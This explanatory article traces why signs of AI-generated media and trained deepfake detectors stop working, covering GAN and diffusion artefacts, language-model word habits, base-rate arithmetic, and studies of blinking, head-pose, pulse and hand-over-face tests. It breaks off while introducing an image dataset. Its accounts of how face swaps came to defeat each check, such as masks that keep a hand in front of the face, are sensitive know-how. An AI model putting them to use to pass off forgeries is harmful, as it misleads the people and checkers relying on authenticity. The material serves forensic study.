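# Why signs of AI-generated media stop working, and how to plan oversight around that

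## What a tell is and why it can expire

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that an artificial intelligence (AI) model, called a generator, has made or substantially altered. Generators tend to leave traces, such as the wrong number of teeth, a face that shimmers along the jaw, or a phrase that turns up far too often. These traces are called tells, and people have long relied on them to judge whether a picture or recording is authentic. People can notice some tells unaided, but only a detector can find others. A detector is a program that judges from the content alone, without a secret key, whether an item is synthetic.

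A tell or a detector expires when it can no longer distinguish synthetic from authentic media, and many tells already have. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or audio of people), reports in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026) that current video generators produce stable faces, without the flicker, warping and distortion around the eyes and jawline that used to be reliable forensic evidence. *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, from the Quebec research institute Mila, lists similar flaws in still images, such as scrambled lettering and extra fingers, that the latest models mostly no longer produce. Why tells expire, and whether they have to, depends on how generators work.

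### How generators produce their output

Every generator described here learns from a large set of examples, and training makes its output more like something that could have come from that set.

Face-swap models put one person's face on another person's body in a video. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) describe the most common design of the time, which they used for most of the 100,000 or so fake clips they made at Facebook. An encoder network compresses both people's faces into a code and learns what the faces have in common, such as lighting and pose. Each person also has a separate decoder network, which rebuilds that person's face from the code. To make the swap, the software encodes a frame of person A and passes the code to person B's decoder, which produces B's face in A's pose and lighting. The result is only a small square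 crop, so another step blends the face into the original frame. This process introduces errors. Many off-the-shelf programs used a mask that stopped at the eyebrows, which could leave the face with two pairs of eyebrows. Poor alignment between frames made the face jitter.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs two networks. One turns random noise into an image. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to sort the mixture better and adjusts the image-making network to cause more mistakes. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who introduced the method, compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. They also worked out what the best possible discriminator would be:

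D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Here p_data(x) is how probable item x is among real data, and p_g(x) is how probable it is among generated data. If an image is nine times as probable under the generator as under the real data, D is 0.1. The formula assumes equal numbers of real and generated items, but it isn't specific to GANs. It lets us define a tell exactly, as a feature on which the two distributions differ. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the training game reaches its optimum when the distributions are identical. D is then ½ for every item, and no tell remains. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real networks stop short of the optimum, so the two distributions still differ, and those differences are the tells.

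Diffusion models took over from GANs as the main source of high-quality images. Training adds random noise to real images in small steps until only noise remains, and teaches a network to estimate the noise in each version. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) explains that to generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The learning objective, which is the quantity that training minimises, can make generated images differ from real ones. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022) found that diffusion models put too little energy into the highest frequencies, which carry the finest detail, and attributed this to the learning objective. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, describes a related effect in variational autoencoders, an older family of models. Minimising the squared error between output and original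 pulls each pixel towards an average, which blurs the picture.

Language models write by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. They learn the statistics of word choice and punctuation from vast amounts of text. Developers then train them on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. This later stage can make their output less like ordinary human writing. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026) writes in *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* that training rewards clear, polite, complete answers so consistently that the model's answers become formulaic, with approval of the user at the start and a summary at the end.

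A tell in text is usually a word, phrase or pattern that models use more often than people do. Researchers at the marketing agency Graphite compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models had written on the same topics, and found nearly 13,000 words, phrases and patterns that the models overused (Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*). Claude Opus 5, for instance, used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as the human writers. The pattern isn't a mistake, and a person could have written any single sentence that uses it.

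### Routes to expiry

Tells most often disappear because generators improve overall. Developers can remove a tell without knowing about it, since any change that makes generated media more like real media may remove it. Lyu credits the disappearance of flicker to video models designed to keep motion and identity consistent over time. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the flaws that annotators found in still portraits, 100 from each of five generators. Malformed teeth appeared in between 20% and 50% of the images from two of the three GANs, and in none from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 or from GPT-5. In images of people wearing glasses, the left and right sides didn't match in more than half of those from each GAN, but matched in all of those from the two newer systems.

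But a newer generator can lose an old tell and acquire a more obvious one. The annotators found an "overly perfect" look in more than half of the images from each of the newer systems and in none of the GAN images. Before any training, participants judging single images were right about 89% of the time in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 test and only about 57% in the test with StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2019.

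Developers also fix particular tells once somebody points them out. For example, most images from StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, contained a blob resembling a water droplet. The developers were puzzled that training had not removed it, because the discriminator should have been able to detect it. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) traced the blob to a step that normalised the network's internal signals, and the droplets disappeared completely when the developers removed that step. Some video detectors look for inconsistencies in signs of life such as blinking and pulse, but *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) notes that newer models easily "fixed" some of these inconsistencies.

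The em dash is a less certain example. Readers had come to treat it as a sign of machine writing. ARY News' *OpenAI finally lets users ban em dashes in ChatGPT custom instructions* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 14 November 2025 that ChatGPT would now leave em dashes out if a user's custom instructions said to. Anthropic's models changed without any such instruction. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that Graphite counted 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words for Claude Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5, far below the human rate. Anyone who still relies on the em dash will now suspect people more often than this model. Druck, who worked on the count, guesses that developers target well-known tells, but the data do not establish which training decisions caused the drop. The less famous habits mostly stayed,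 as Graphite found 2,666 tells in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5.

A tell can also expire because a new type of generator never had it. GAN images carry a regular grid pattern that shows up when an analyst breaks the image into its spatial frequencies. *GenImage* (2023), a large benchmark for detectors, shows this grid in GAN images but little trace of it in real photographs or diffusion images. After image generation moved to diffusion models, *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* tested the leading GAN detectors and found that they could not reliably tell diffusion images from real ones. Retraining on diffusion images made detection almost perfect again, and the retrained detectors also worked on GAN images. The diffusion images therefore still had tells, but not the ones the old detectors had learned. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes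 the general point that early cues often reflected a particular generator design more than synthetic origin itself.

Compression and reposting can erase a tell before it reaches the viewer, even if the generator stays the same. Social networks shrink and recompress what users upload, and users add captions, stickers and filters. *TrueFake* (2025) posted 60,000 real and synthetic images to three networks and found that Facebook degraded them most, while X left images of up to 768 by 768 pixels untouched. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what overlays do to video. One detector's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 44.6% when scrolling comments, a common feature of Chinese video sites, ran across the picture.

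Reposting does not remove every tell. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) finds that detectors built on large general-purpose vision models depend mostly on an image's coarse and medium-scale statistics. Resizing and compression leave those statistics largely intact, so the tells most at risk from reposting are those in fine detail.

### Error rates and the base rate

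A detector usually gives each item a score, and its operator flags everything above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of synthetic items flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of authentic items wrongly flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. Yang and colleagues instead count authentic media as the "positive" class, so their false negatives are what most authors call false positives. In the usual terms, they found that heavy skin smoothing, an ordinary beauty filter, raised one detector's false positive rate from 27.1% to 39.3%.

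Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. As a detector expires, its AUC falls towards 0.5. Every detector would have an AUC of 0.5 if a generator reached the optimum that Goodfellow and colleagues described. The AUC does not depend on the operator's threshold, so a detector can still rank fakes above real items fairly well while a threshold from last year flags far too many items or far too few.

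Nor does the AUC reflect how common fakes are, and this matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose that 1% of the images on a site are fake, and that a detector flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the real images. Of 10,000 images, 100 are fake and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are real and it flags 495 of those. That makes 585 flags, of which 90 are right, or about 15%. In general, where π is the share of items that are fake, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate,

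share of flags that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table applies the formula to a detector that catches 90% of fakes.

| Share of items that are fake | Flags that are right, 5% false positive rate | Flags that are right, 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Test sets often contain about as many fakes as real items, so they belong in the top row. Most uses of a detector belong in the lower rows, where fakes are rarer. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives 1% as a plausible rate for synthetic images in a general stream of content, and Dolhansky and colleagues thought in 2020 that face-swapped videos might be fewer than one in a million. At that rate, even the better detector in the table would raise roughly 11,000 false alarms for every fake it caught. Security researchers call this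 the base-rate fallacy, after Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting computer intrusions.

As a rule of thumb, when fakes become ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep flags as trustworthy as before. How trustworthy they need to be depends on what is done in response to them. In an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to a call-back before a large bank transfer, but not if it blocks routine calls.

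If the tell expires and the detector's true positive rate in the example drops from 90% to 5%, with nothing else changing, the site still gets 500 flags, down from 585. Only 5 of those flags are correct, which is no better than picking images at random. An operator who watched only the number of flags might attribute the drop to a quiet week.

### Capability gaps and stable asymmetries

A newspaper editor who receives a photograph of a minister accepting an envelope can check the minister's hands. If a hand has six fingers, the photograph is probably synthetic. But this check relies on a capability gap, something that current generators do badly and later ones may do well. Photographs of hands are plentiful, and the check becomes weaker as generators get better at imitating them.

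Suppose the photograph supposedly comes from a news agency that signs its files with a secret key, a long number that only the agency holds. The agency's software uses the key and the file's contents to compute a short code. The editor can use a matching public key to confirm that the code belongs to this file and that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. A forger with a flawless generator could produce the picture but not the code, because realistic pixels carry no information about the key. This is a stable asymmetry, an advantage for the checker that does not shrink merely because generators improve. An independent record of the event, such as another photographer's footage, can give the same kind of advantage, as can the key behind a watermark, a hidden pattern that a generator puts into its own output.

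A check can work for a long time and still depend on a capability gap. The coarse statistical traces in diffusion images have survived several generations of models and may survive more, but they exist only because the distribution of generated images differs from that of real ones. A different model design or training objective could remove them.

Stable asymmetries can also fail for reasons other than better generation. If someone steals or leaks the agency's key, any forgery signed with it will pass. The agency may sign a photograph of a staged scene. A screenshot may drop the signature, in which case the editor learns nothing from the check. Jia and colleagues add that a valid signature can cover a record that omits the disputed edit, and that the check depends on keys and issuers the editor has reason to trust. These failures call for guarded keys and careful record-keeping. Some are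 reversible, since an agency that discovers a leak can revoke the key and sign with a new one.

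## Blinking, pulse and the covered face: tells in video of people, from 2018

A living face constantly blinks, moves and changes colour. Early face-swap programs copied how a face looks in photographs and missed much of this, so from 2018 researchers built tests around what was missing. All of these tests relied on capability gaps, though the evidence for some of those gaps was weak from the start.

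### Blinking

Siwei Lyu and a student found the first of these tells in 2018 by watching many fakes and making some themselves. "The faces did not blink!" Lyu recalls in *Outsmarting Deepfake Video*, in Communications of the ACM. Generators at the time learned a face from still photographs, and people rarely publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut.

*In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) estimates how often a photograph catches a blink. An adult at rest blinks about 17 times a minute, and each blink lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, so a photograph taken at a random moment with an exposure of 1/30 of a second would catch a blink about 7.5% of the time. The share is much lower among photographs that people choose to put online.

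Their test finds the face in each frame and locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes. It then rotates and scales the face to a standard position, to remove the effect of head movement, and crops each eye. A convolutional network, a type suited to images, reduces each eye image to a list of features. A recurrent network, which retains information from one frame to the next, processes these lists in order and estimates the probability that the eye is closed. The earlier frames help when a frame is ambiguous, because an eye that was open a moment ago and had not begun to close is probably still open.

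To train and test the system, Li and colleagues downloaded 50 real clips of different people, each about 30 seconds long with at least one blink, and labelled both eyes in every frame. They trained on 40 clips and tested on 10. They compared the full system with the image network alone and with the eye aspect ratio, an older measure that needs only six landmarks per eye:

EAR = (‖p2 − p6‖ + ‖p3 − p5‖) / (2‖p1 − p4‖)

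Here p1 and p4 are the corners of the eye, and the other two pairs are points on the upper and lower lids, so the ratio falls as the eye closes. The full system scored 0.99, the image network 0.98 and the eye aspect ratio 0.79.

These scores measure how well each method distinguishes an open eye from a closed one in real video, not how well it detects fakes. Li and colleagues also made 49 face-swapped videos, but they give no score for telling those from real ones. They give an example in which the real face blinks within six seconds and the fake one doesn't.

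A lack of blinking is stronger evidence of a fake in a longer clip. If people blinked at random, an average of 17 times a minute, about 18% of six-second stretches of real video would have no blinks. People blink less when they read, about 4.5 times a minute (the paper prints "blinks/second", evidently a slip). At that rate, 64% of six-second stretches would have no blinks, as would about one in ten 30-second clips. Li and colleagues remark that many politicians are probably reading when they appear on camera.

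Fakes that blinked appeared "not long after" the results came out, according to Communications of the ACM. Lutz and Bassett (2021), in *DeepFake Detection with Inconsistent Head Poses*, explain that newer fakes got round the test because their training data included pictures of the subject blinking. In March 2022, even a crude fake of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender showed him blinking.

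### Head pose

Lyu's next tell came from the way a face swap replaces the middle of the face but leaves the outline of the head unchanged. Yang, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses*, found that the swap moved facial landmarks by about 1.5 pixels on average in a face image 64 pixels wide. A viewer may not notice such a shift, but software that estimates which way a head is facing may give different answers for the middle of the face and the whole face. The two estimates were mostly within about 11 degrees of each other in real images and 11 to 23 degrees apart in most fakes.

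A simple classifier trained on these differences had an AUC of 0.89 on single frames and 0.974 on whole videos. The whole-video figure comes from only 14 real and 14 fake clips, from the same small collection as the training clips.

By the time Lutz and Bassett repeated the head-pose test in 2021, the original paper had nearly 200 citations. They found that the test's performance did not carry over to any data beyond that paper's, for reasons that did not depend on generators improving. One reason was the landmark software, which learns from intact faces and has to cope with sunglasses and stray hair. When Lutz and Bassett grotesquely shrank the middle of a face, the software moved its estimate of the outline inwards to match, hiding the mismatch that the test was looking for. The pose calculation also often settled on a badly wrong answer, though correcting this did not make the test work.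 The pose estimates also contained enough information to identify individual people, so a classifier could score well by learning the facial structure of the people in its training set.

### Pulse

The amount of blood in the skin rises and falls with each heartbeat. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the skin changes colour very slightly. The change is too small to see, but software can recover it by averaging the colour of a patch of skin in each frame. This technique is called remote photoplethysmography, or rPPG. A resting pulse of 60 to 90 beats a minute appears as a colour change that repeats 1 to 1.5 times a second.

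Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019), in *FakeCatcher*, reasoned that generators would not reproduce this pulse signal consistently across a face or over time. One heart supplies blood to the whole face, so the signals from the two cheeks and the middle of the face should agree. In a test on 150 pairs of videos, each with one real and one fake, they identified the real one 99.39% of the time by comparing those signals.

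Judging a single video was harder, and their first classifier was right about 83% of the time. They then divided the middle of the face into 32 patches, arranged the patches' signals over 128 frames as a small image, and added each patch's frequency spectrum to it. A convolutional network trained on these images was 96% accurate on the research collection FaceForensics, 91.5% on another collection, Celeb-DF, and 91.07% on 142 videos they had gathered from news sites and other sources.

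The premise no longer holds for good face swaps. For *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues filmed twelve people in a studio and recorded electrocardiograms of some of them. From the footage they made 858 fakes with one face-swap method and 32 with DeepFaceLive, a free program that swaps faces in real time. They then measured the pulse in each video over ten-second windows, subtracting any fluctuation that also appeared in the background. The fakes had a pulse that matched that of the person in the driver video, which supplies a fake's movements and expressions. On average, the estimates were off by 1.80 beats a minute for real videos, 1.85 for the first set of fakes and 3.24 for the DeepFaceLive fakes.

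These fakes had a pulse even though nobody had programmed one in. A face swap builds each frame from the corresponding frame of the driver video, so a generator that reproduces skin tone and lighting closely enough will presumably reproduce the pulse too. "I guess that's the fate of all deepfake detectors," Peter Eisert, a co-author of the study, told BBC Science Focus.

The copied signal was weaker than the original, and in fakes from FaceForensics++, an older and more compressed collection, it often bore little relation to the driver's pulse. Seibold and colleagues note that much of the earlier research used low-quality video. They suggest looking at where the blood flows, since a fake may have the right overall pulse but an implausible pattern across the face. A detector trained on maps of local blood flow reached an AUC of 0.874 in a preliminary experiment on part of their own data. The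 security writer Bruce Schneier expects generators to start mimicking that pattern too (*Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race*, 2025).

Pulse detection did poorly in a 2026 test on talking-face fakes, which animate a single photograph to match recorded speech. It ought to work best on these fakes, because they involve no filmed skin from which a pulse could carry over. Othmane Harraq and Tamer Aldwairi of Temple University proposed pulse-derived signals for them in *PulseGuard* in July 2026 and published the test four months later.

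Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, found that a crude measure of colour change separated talking-face fakes from real videos with an AUC of 0.998. A specialised pulse extractor scored only 0.869, which would be strange if the pulse were what distinguished the fakes. The crude measure also scored 0.998 when they ran it on the background. Ciftci and colleagues had not run their detector on whole frames because, they said, a background contains no biological signal.

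The other controls supported the same conclusion. Changes in colour at 4 to 12 a second, faster than any plausible heartbeat, separated real videos from fakes better than changes at heart-rate speeds did. When Harraq and Aldwairi added an artificial pulse to the fakes' signals, the detector still classified only 2.5% of them as real, compared with 2.0% before.

The detector seems to have been picking up flicker. Harraq and Aldwairi recreated each of 199 real videos by animating its first frame, and the copies could be distinguished from the originals with an AUC of up to 0.931. When they instead rebuilt every frame from itself, the AUC was only 0.582. They suggest that small colour errors vary from one generated frame to the next because nothing ties them together. If so, the tell is an ordinary capability gap, and current video generators may already have closed it, since Lyu says they no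 longer flicker.

The detector had also learned to recognise its training collection. When Harraq and Aldwairi gave it real videos from FaceForensics++, it flagged 99.1% of them as fake. They built their own classifiers, modelled on published ones, so these results may not apply to every pulse detector. The one published system they could run, DeepFakesON-Phys, had a reported AUC of 0.999 on an earlier version of Celeb-DF but scored 0.575 on the talking faces.

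Such a mistake could go unnoticed for years because, as *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) points out, many deepfake collections include no measured pulse to check the signal against. There had been a warning, though, in a 2020 result that Seibold and colleagues cite. Ciftci's own group found that frequencies above the heart-rate range separated real from fake better than those within it.

### The covered or turned face

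In a live call, the person checking can ask the caller to do something that a face swap handles badly. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed this, arguing that it is easier to devise challenges than to develop deepfake technology.

A real-time face swap has to rebuild and blend the face in every webcam frame, at 15 or more frames a second. When a hand crosses the face, the network receives an image unlike those it was trained on. The program also needs a segmentation step, which marks what is in front of the face. Without that step, it may paint the new face over the fingers, so the hand seems to vanish.

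A network that has learned the target mainly from frontal pictures renders a turned head poorly. In *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) trained separate models on footage of one person looking left, right, up or down. Each model worked well only near its own direction, but a model trained on all four directions handled them all.

For the main experiment, the researchers recorded 47 people, each performing up to eight challenges, such as covering the face with a hand, poking a cheek and putting on sunglasses. Each person took a turn as the target while the others played impostors, and three generators produced nearly 56,000 fakes from the recordings. Forty-three evaluators who had passed a test on recognising flaws rated a sample of 150 videos, and their ratings separated fake from real with an AUC of 0.886. An automated score reached 0.801, while two existing detectors barely beat chance.

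Covering the face with a hand was the most effective challenge, as measured by the automated score. The hand came through well enough for the software to register the action in only 6% to 11% of the fakes. Head movement was much less effective, and fakes from the two face-swap programs passed the same check about 98% of the time. But the software required only turns of more than 10 degrees, so these figures are weak evidence about a full turn to profile. The automated score is also hard to apply to real calls, because it compares each fake with genuine video of the target doing the same thing, which somebody answering a call rarely has.

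Mittal and colleagues also tried to strengthen the attack. They gave one of the programs, DeepFaceLab, more varied footage of the target, a segmentation step made for that person and about three weeks of training. The improved deepfake withstood several challenges, particularly those that covered the face. A sequence of four challenges still exposed it, and evaluators' average ratings of visible damage rose close to 90%.

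An attacker can now get much of this protection from a free program. FaceFusion works from a few reference photographs and has an optional mask that keeps hands and other objects in front of the swapped face. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested it with the mask on, alongside DeepFaceLive, in 108 live sessions with six people. A detector that had not been trained on either program's output scored the video while the callers performed random actions. The table gives the detector's AUC for each kind of action.

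| What the caller did | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Did two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Against FaceFusion, asking the caller to put a hand over their face worked less well than asking them to sit still. In the table, this is the only difference from sitting still with a 95% interval that excludes zero. Firc and colleagues call the result exploratory because they made eight such comparisons. The mask is probably the cause, but they did not test this by repeating the sessions with the mask off. A hand also hides part of the fake face, which leaves less of it for the detector to analyze.

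The figures are better for head turns, but with six people the intervals are too wide to conclude that turning helps. Combining all the actions in a session raised the AUC to 0.988, from 0.878 for the opening seconds of stillness.

The complete system, which combined several signals, missed 2 of 72 attacks and rejected 4 of 36 genuine callers, a false positive rate of 11%. At these error rates, if one caller in a thousand were an impostor, fewer than 1% of the callers it rejected would be impostors.

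Firc and colleagues also noticed that attackers typically took about a second longer to complete the actions. The delay was most telling for the covered face, the challenge on which the detector did worst against FaceFusion. But much of the delay may come from the time the software needs to make and transmit the swap, and faster programs and hardware would shorten that time.

Choosing actions at random gives the checker one lasting advantage, because nobody can record a response in advance to a request they cannot predict. It does not stop a generator that responds live. Lyu expects generators to synthesize entire call participants in real time. A generator that draws the hand along with the face would have no separate face to paste over the hand. In a University at Buffalo notice about a television interview, he says some simple tricks still work on live calls but the technology is advancing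 quickly.

### How long each tell lasted

| Tell | Test published | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No blinking | 2018 | Blinking fakes "not long after" |
| Mismatched head pose | 2018 | Failed on other data, 2021 |
| No pulse | 2019 | Driver's pulse in good face swaps, 2025; flicker mistaken for pulse, 2026 |
| Hand over the face | 2022 | Adapted generator by 2024; masked FaceFusion, 2026 |

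For at least some generators, a missing pulse had stopped being a usable tell years before the 2025 study, if it ever was one. Seibold and colleagues found plausible heart rates in most of the fakes they examined from KoDF, a collection published in 2021, and they cite 2019 work that had already found heartbeat-like signals in deepfakes. The dates of publication and refutation make the pulse look like the most durable tell, but the gap between them partly reflects how long it took somebody to run the right check.

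Blinking is the best candidate for a flaw that developers fixed because a test for it was published. The fix came soon after publication and addressed the exact cause that Li and colleagues had named. Lyu believes that developers correct their models once they know how detectors work. But switching from photographs to video frames for training would have introduced blinks even if the developer had never heard of the test, and no developer's account settles which happened.

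The pulse returned as a by-product of copying the driver's face more faithfully. The mask that protects a hand in front of the face is a deliberate fix, but its makers may not have had detection in mind. Mittal and colleagues already described segmentation as an optional part of face-swap programs, used to improve the picture, and it is useful to anyone who touches their face on camera.

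## Trained detectors for images and video, from 2019

The tests for blinking, head pose and pulse each began with someone's idea about what fakes lack. Developers can build a trained detector without such an idea. They collect real and synthetic examples, label them, and train a neural network to separate the two by whatever differences it finds.

### What a detector learns

The network gives each image a score between 0 and 1, which serves as its estimate of the probability that the image is synthetic. Training compares the score with the label and adjusts the network to reduce the log loss:

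log loss = −ln(probability given to the correct label)

For a fake, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Over many thousands of examples, the network comes to rely on whichever features reduce the average loss.

Those features need not come from the generator. If the real training images are more heavily compressed than the fakes, the network can separate them by compression alone, which won't help it on images without that difference. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) cites an analysis that found such shortcuts, in both compression and resolution, in the GenImage benchmark.

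In a face swap, the border of the pasted face is a more useful feature. Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) made some of the fakes in *FaceForensics++* with DeepFakes, a program that fits the new face into the frame by Poisson blending. This shifts the patch's colours to match the surroundings at the edge, while keeping the contrasts within the patch. Sharpness and noise may still differ across the border, because the two sides come from different sources. Dolhansky and colleagues blended only a narrow strip along the edge, because blending the whole face often produced an average of the two people.

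A later method trains a detector without forgeries, by blending real images with themselves to imitate such borders. In figures that Miyachi and Uys quote, this detector had an AUC of 0.955 on one face-swap program and 0.759 on another. Shrinking the images to 128 pixels lowered its overall AUC from 0.857 to 0.361, which is worse than chance.

The grid pattern in GAN images comes from enlargement, not blending. The GAN starts from a small array of numbers and enlarges it in several steps. One common way to double the size is to insert a zero between each pair of neighbours and let a filter fill the gaps. Take a single row of pixels with spectrum X(f), where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. With the zeros inserted, its spectrum is

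Y(f) = X(2f)

X repeats with period 1, so Y contains the original spectrum, squeezed into the low frequencies, and a copy of it centred on f = ½. An ideal filter would remove the copy, but a learned filter may leave some of it. After several doublings, the remnants lie at regular intervals in the spectrum and form a fine repeating texture in the image.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, made these remnants visible. They subtracted a blurred copy from each image to leave only the fine detail, then averaged the spectra of up to 2,000 images from each generator. For most generators, the averaged spectra showed dots or lines that were absent for real photographs. ProGAN and BigGAN, two of the best GANs of the time, produced few. Face swaps showed no obvious pattern, perhaps because resizing, blending and video compression had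 disturbed the remnants.

### High scores and an early warning

Rössler and colleagues gave researchers the first large training set for face manipulation. They took 1,000 YouTube videos and altered each with three programs, two that swapped faces and one that transferred expressions. A later version added a fourth program. Their best detector, the network XceptionNet, used only a crop around the face. It classified 99.4% of uncompressed frames correctly, 97.5% after light compression and 85.5% after heavy compression. People classified about 61% of the heavily compressed frames correctly. An older method based on hand-designed statistics fell from 97.6% on uncompressed frames to 56.4% on heavily compressed ones.

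They also set up a public benchmark with hidden labels. They used the same three programs on 700 new videos, resized and compressed them in undisclosed ways, and picked one difficult frame from each. XceptionNet's accuracy on these frames was 78.3%. The programs had not improved, so a fall of this size can come from unfamiliar videos and harder frames alone.

In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested nine well-known detectors, several of them trained on FaceForensics++, on fakes from newer methods such as diffusion models. Many of the detectors did markedly worse on these fakes.

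Wang and colleagues tested whether a detector could recognise images from generators it hadn't been trained on. They trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from ProGAN, and tested it on 11 generators. They scored it by average precision, which, like the AUC, needs no threshold. A perfect detector scores 100, and guessing scores 50 when half the images are fake. Their most balanced version averaged 92.6. It scored 99.1 on StyleGAN2, which came out after they first wrote the paper.

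Much of this success came from deliberately damaging the training images. When Wang and colleagues randomly blurred and compressed half of them, the detector's score on images from one GAN rose from 67.0 to 98.1. But its score on images from a program that sharpens low-resolution photographs fell from 93.6 to 63.9, because that program leaves traces only in the fine detail that blurring removes.

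The detector must have relied on more than the grid pattern. It was trained on images from ProGAN, which leaves little visible grid, and it still recognised ProGAN images perfectly after blurring and compression. Wang and colleagues concluded that generators at the time shared flaws at several scales.

Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) were less hopeful. In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, they judged that detectors were not yet robust enough for practical use.

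The "for now" in Wang and colleagues' title refers to the optimum that Goodfellow and colleagues had described, which no GAN had yet reached. Wang and colleagues added that a forger needs only one image to pass. If a detector catches 90% of a generator's output, a forger who can run the detector needs ten attempts on average to get an image through. Their detector also did no better than chance on faces reshaped with an ordinary Photoshop tool.

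The same detector was right 51.3% of the time on Community Forensics, a 2025 benchmark with many newer generators, according to results that Miyachi and Uys reproduce. Diffusion models had replaced the GANs whose images the detector was trained on.

### Unfamiliar media

In 2020, the Deepfake Detection Challenge tested detectors from 2,114 teams. Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and others offered a million dollars in prizes. The final test used 10,000 clips that no team had seen. Half came from the same filming project as the training clips but showed different actors, and the other half came from the internet.

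Dolhansky and colleagues ranked the entries by log loss. A model that assigns every clip a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and about 40% of the submissions did worse than that. Selim Seferbekov's winning model scored 0.198 on the project's own clips and 0.661 on clips from the internet. These scores mean that it typically gave the correct answer a probability of 82% on the project's clips and 52% on the internet clips.

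*Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Euler Video Magnification* (2021) gives the best system's accuracy as 82.56%, but a single figure does not show this split. Of the top five teams, the third-placed team had the best score on the project's clips (0.170) and the worst on the internet clips (0.704). It would have scored slightly better on the internet clips by always answering 0.5.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the models could still rank internet clips to some extent, with a best AUC of 0.734. Submissions that did well on the project's clips also tended to do well on internet clips. As with the FaceForensics++ benchmark, the fall in performance is little evidence that detectors stop working over time, because the training and test clips dated from the same period.

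In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on media that people had come across in 2024. They collected 45 hours of video and 1,975 images from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service whose first users were journalists and fact-checkers, and from posts on X that users had flagged. Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checks and looking for visible flaws. The team's leader re-checked a tenth of the labels and disagreed about real versus fake in 2.1% of videos and no images.

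The reported average fall in AUC was 50% for video detectors and 45% for image detectors, compared with the datasets on which developers had originally tested them. The published scores for the three video detectors give a fall of about 41%. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing scores an AUC of 0.5. The image detectors' average fell from 0.97 to 0.54, so they lost more than nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing.

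The fall in accuracy had several causes. Two of the video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos. The gap shrank to 5.4% after further training on part of the new collection, so that part of the fall looks like expiry. Other errors came from assumptions in the detectors' design. Accuracy was 31% lower when a video mixed real and fake faces, and 17.4% lower when the alteration was somewhere other than the face. People had also submitted many of the items because they could not judge them unaided, so the collection was harder than typical posts.

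Commercial detectors did better, with a best AUC of 0.79 on video and 0.90 on images. One open-source video detector reached 0.82 after the further training, so much of the commercial advantage may come from more suitable training data.

### Three years of images from X

To isolate the effect of newer generators, a test needs images from the same source over several years. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) presents such a test, built from Community Notes, where users of X write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. Its dataset, CONVEX, pairs more than 150,000 notes with the images or videos they concern.

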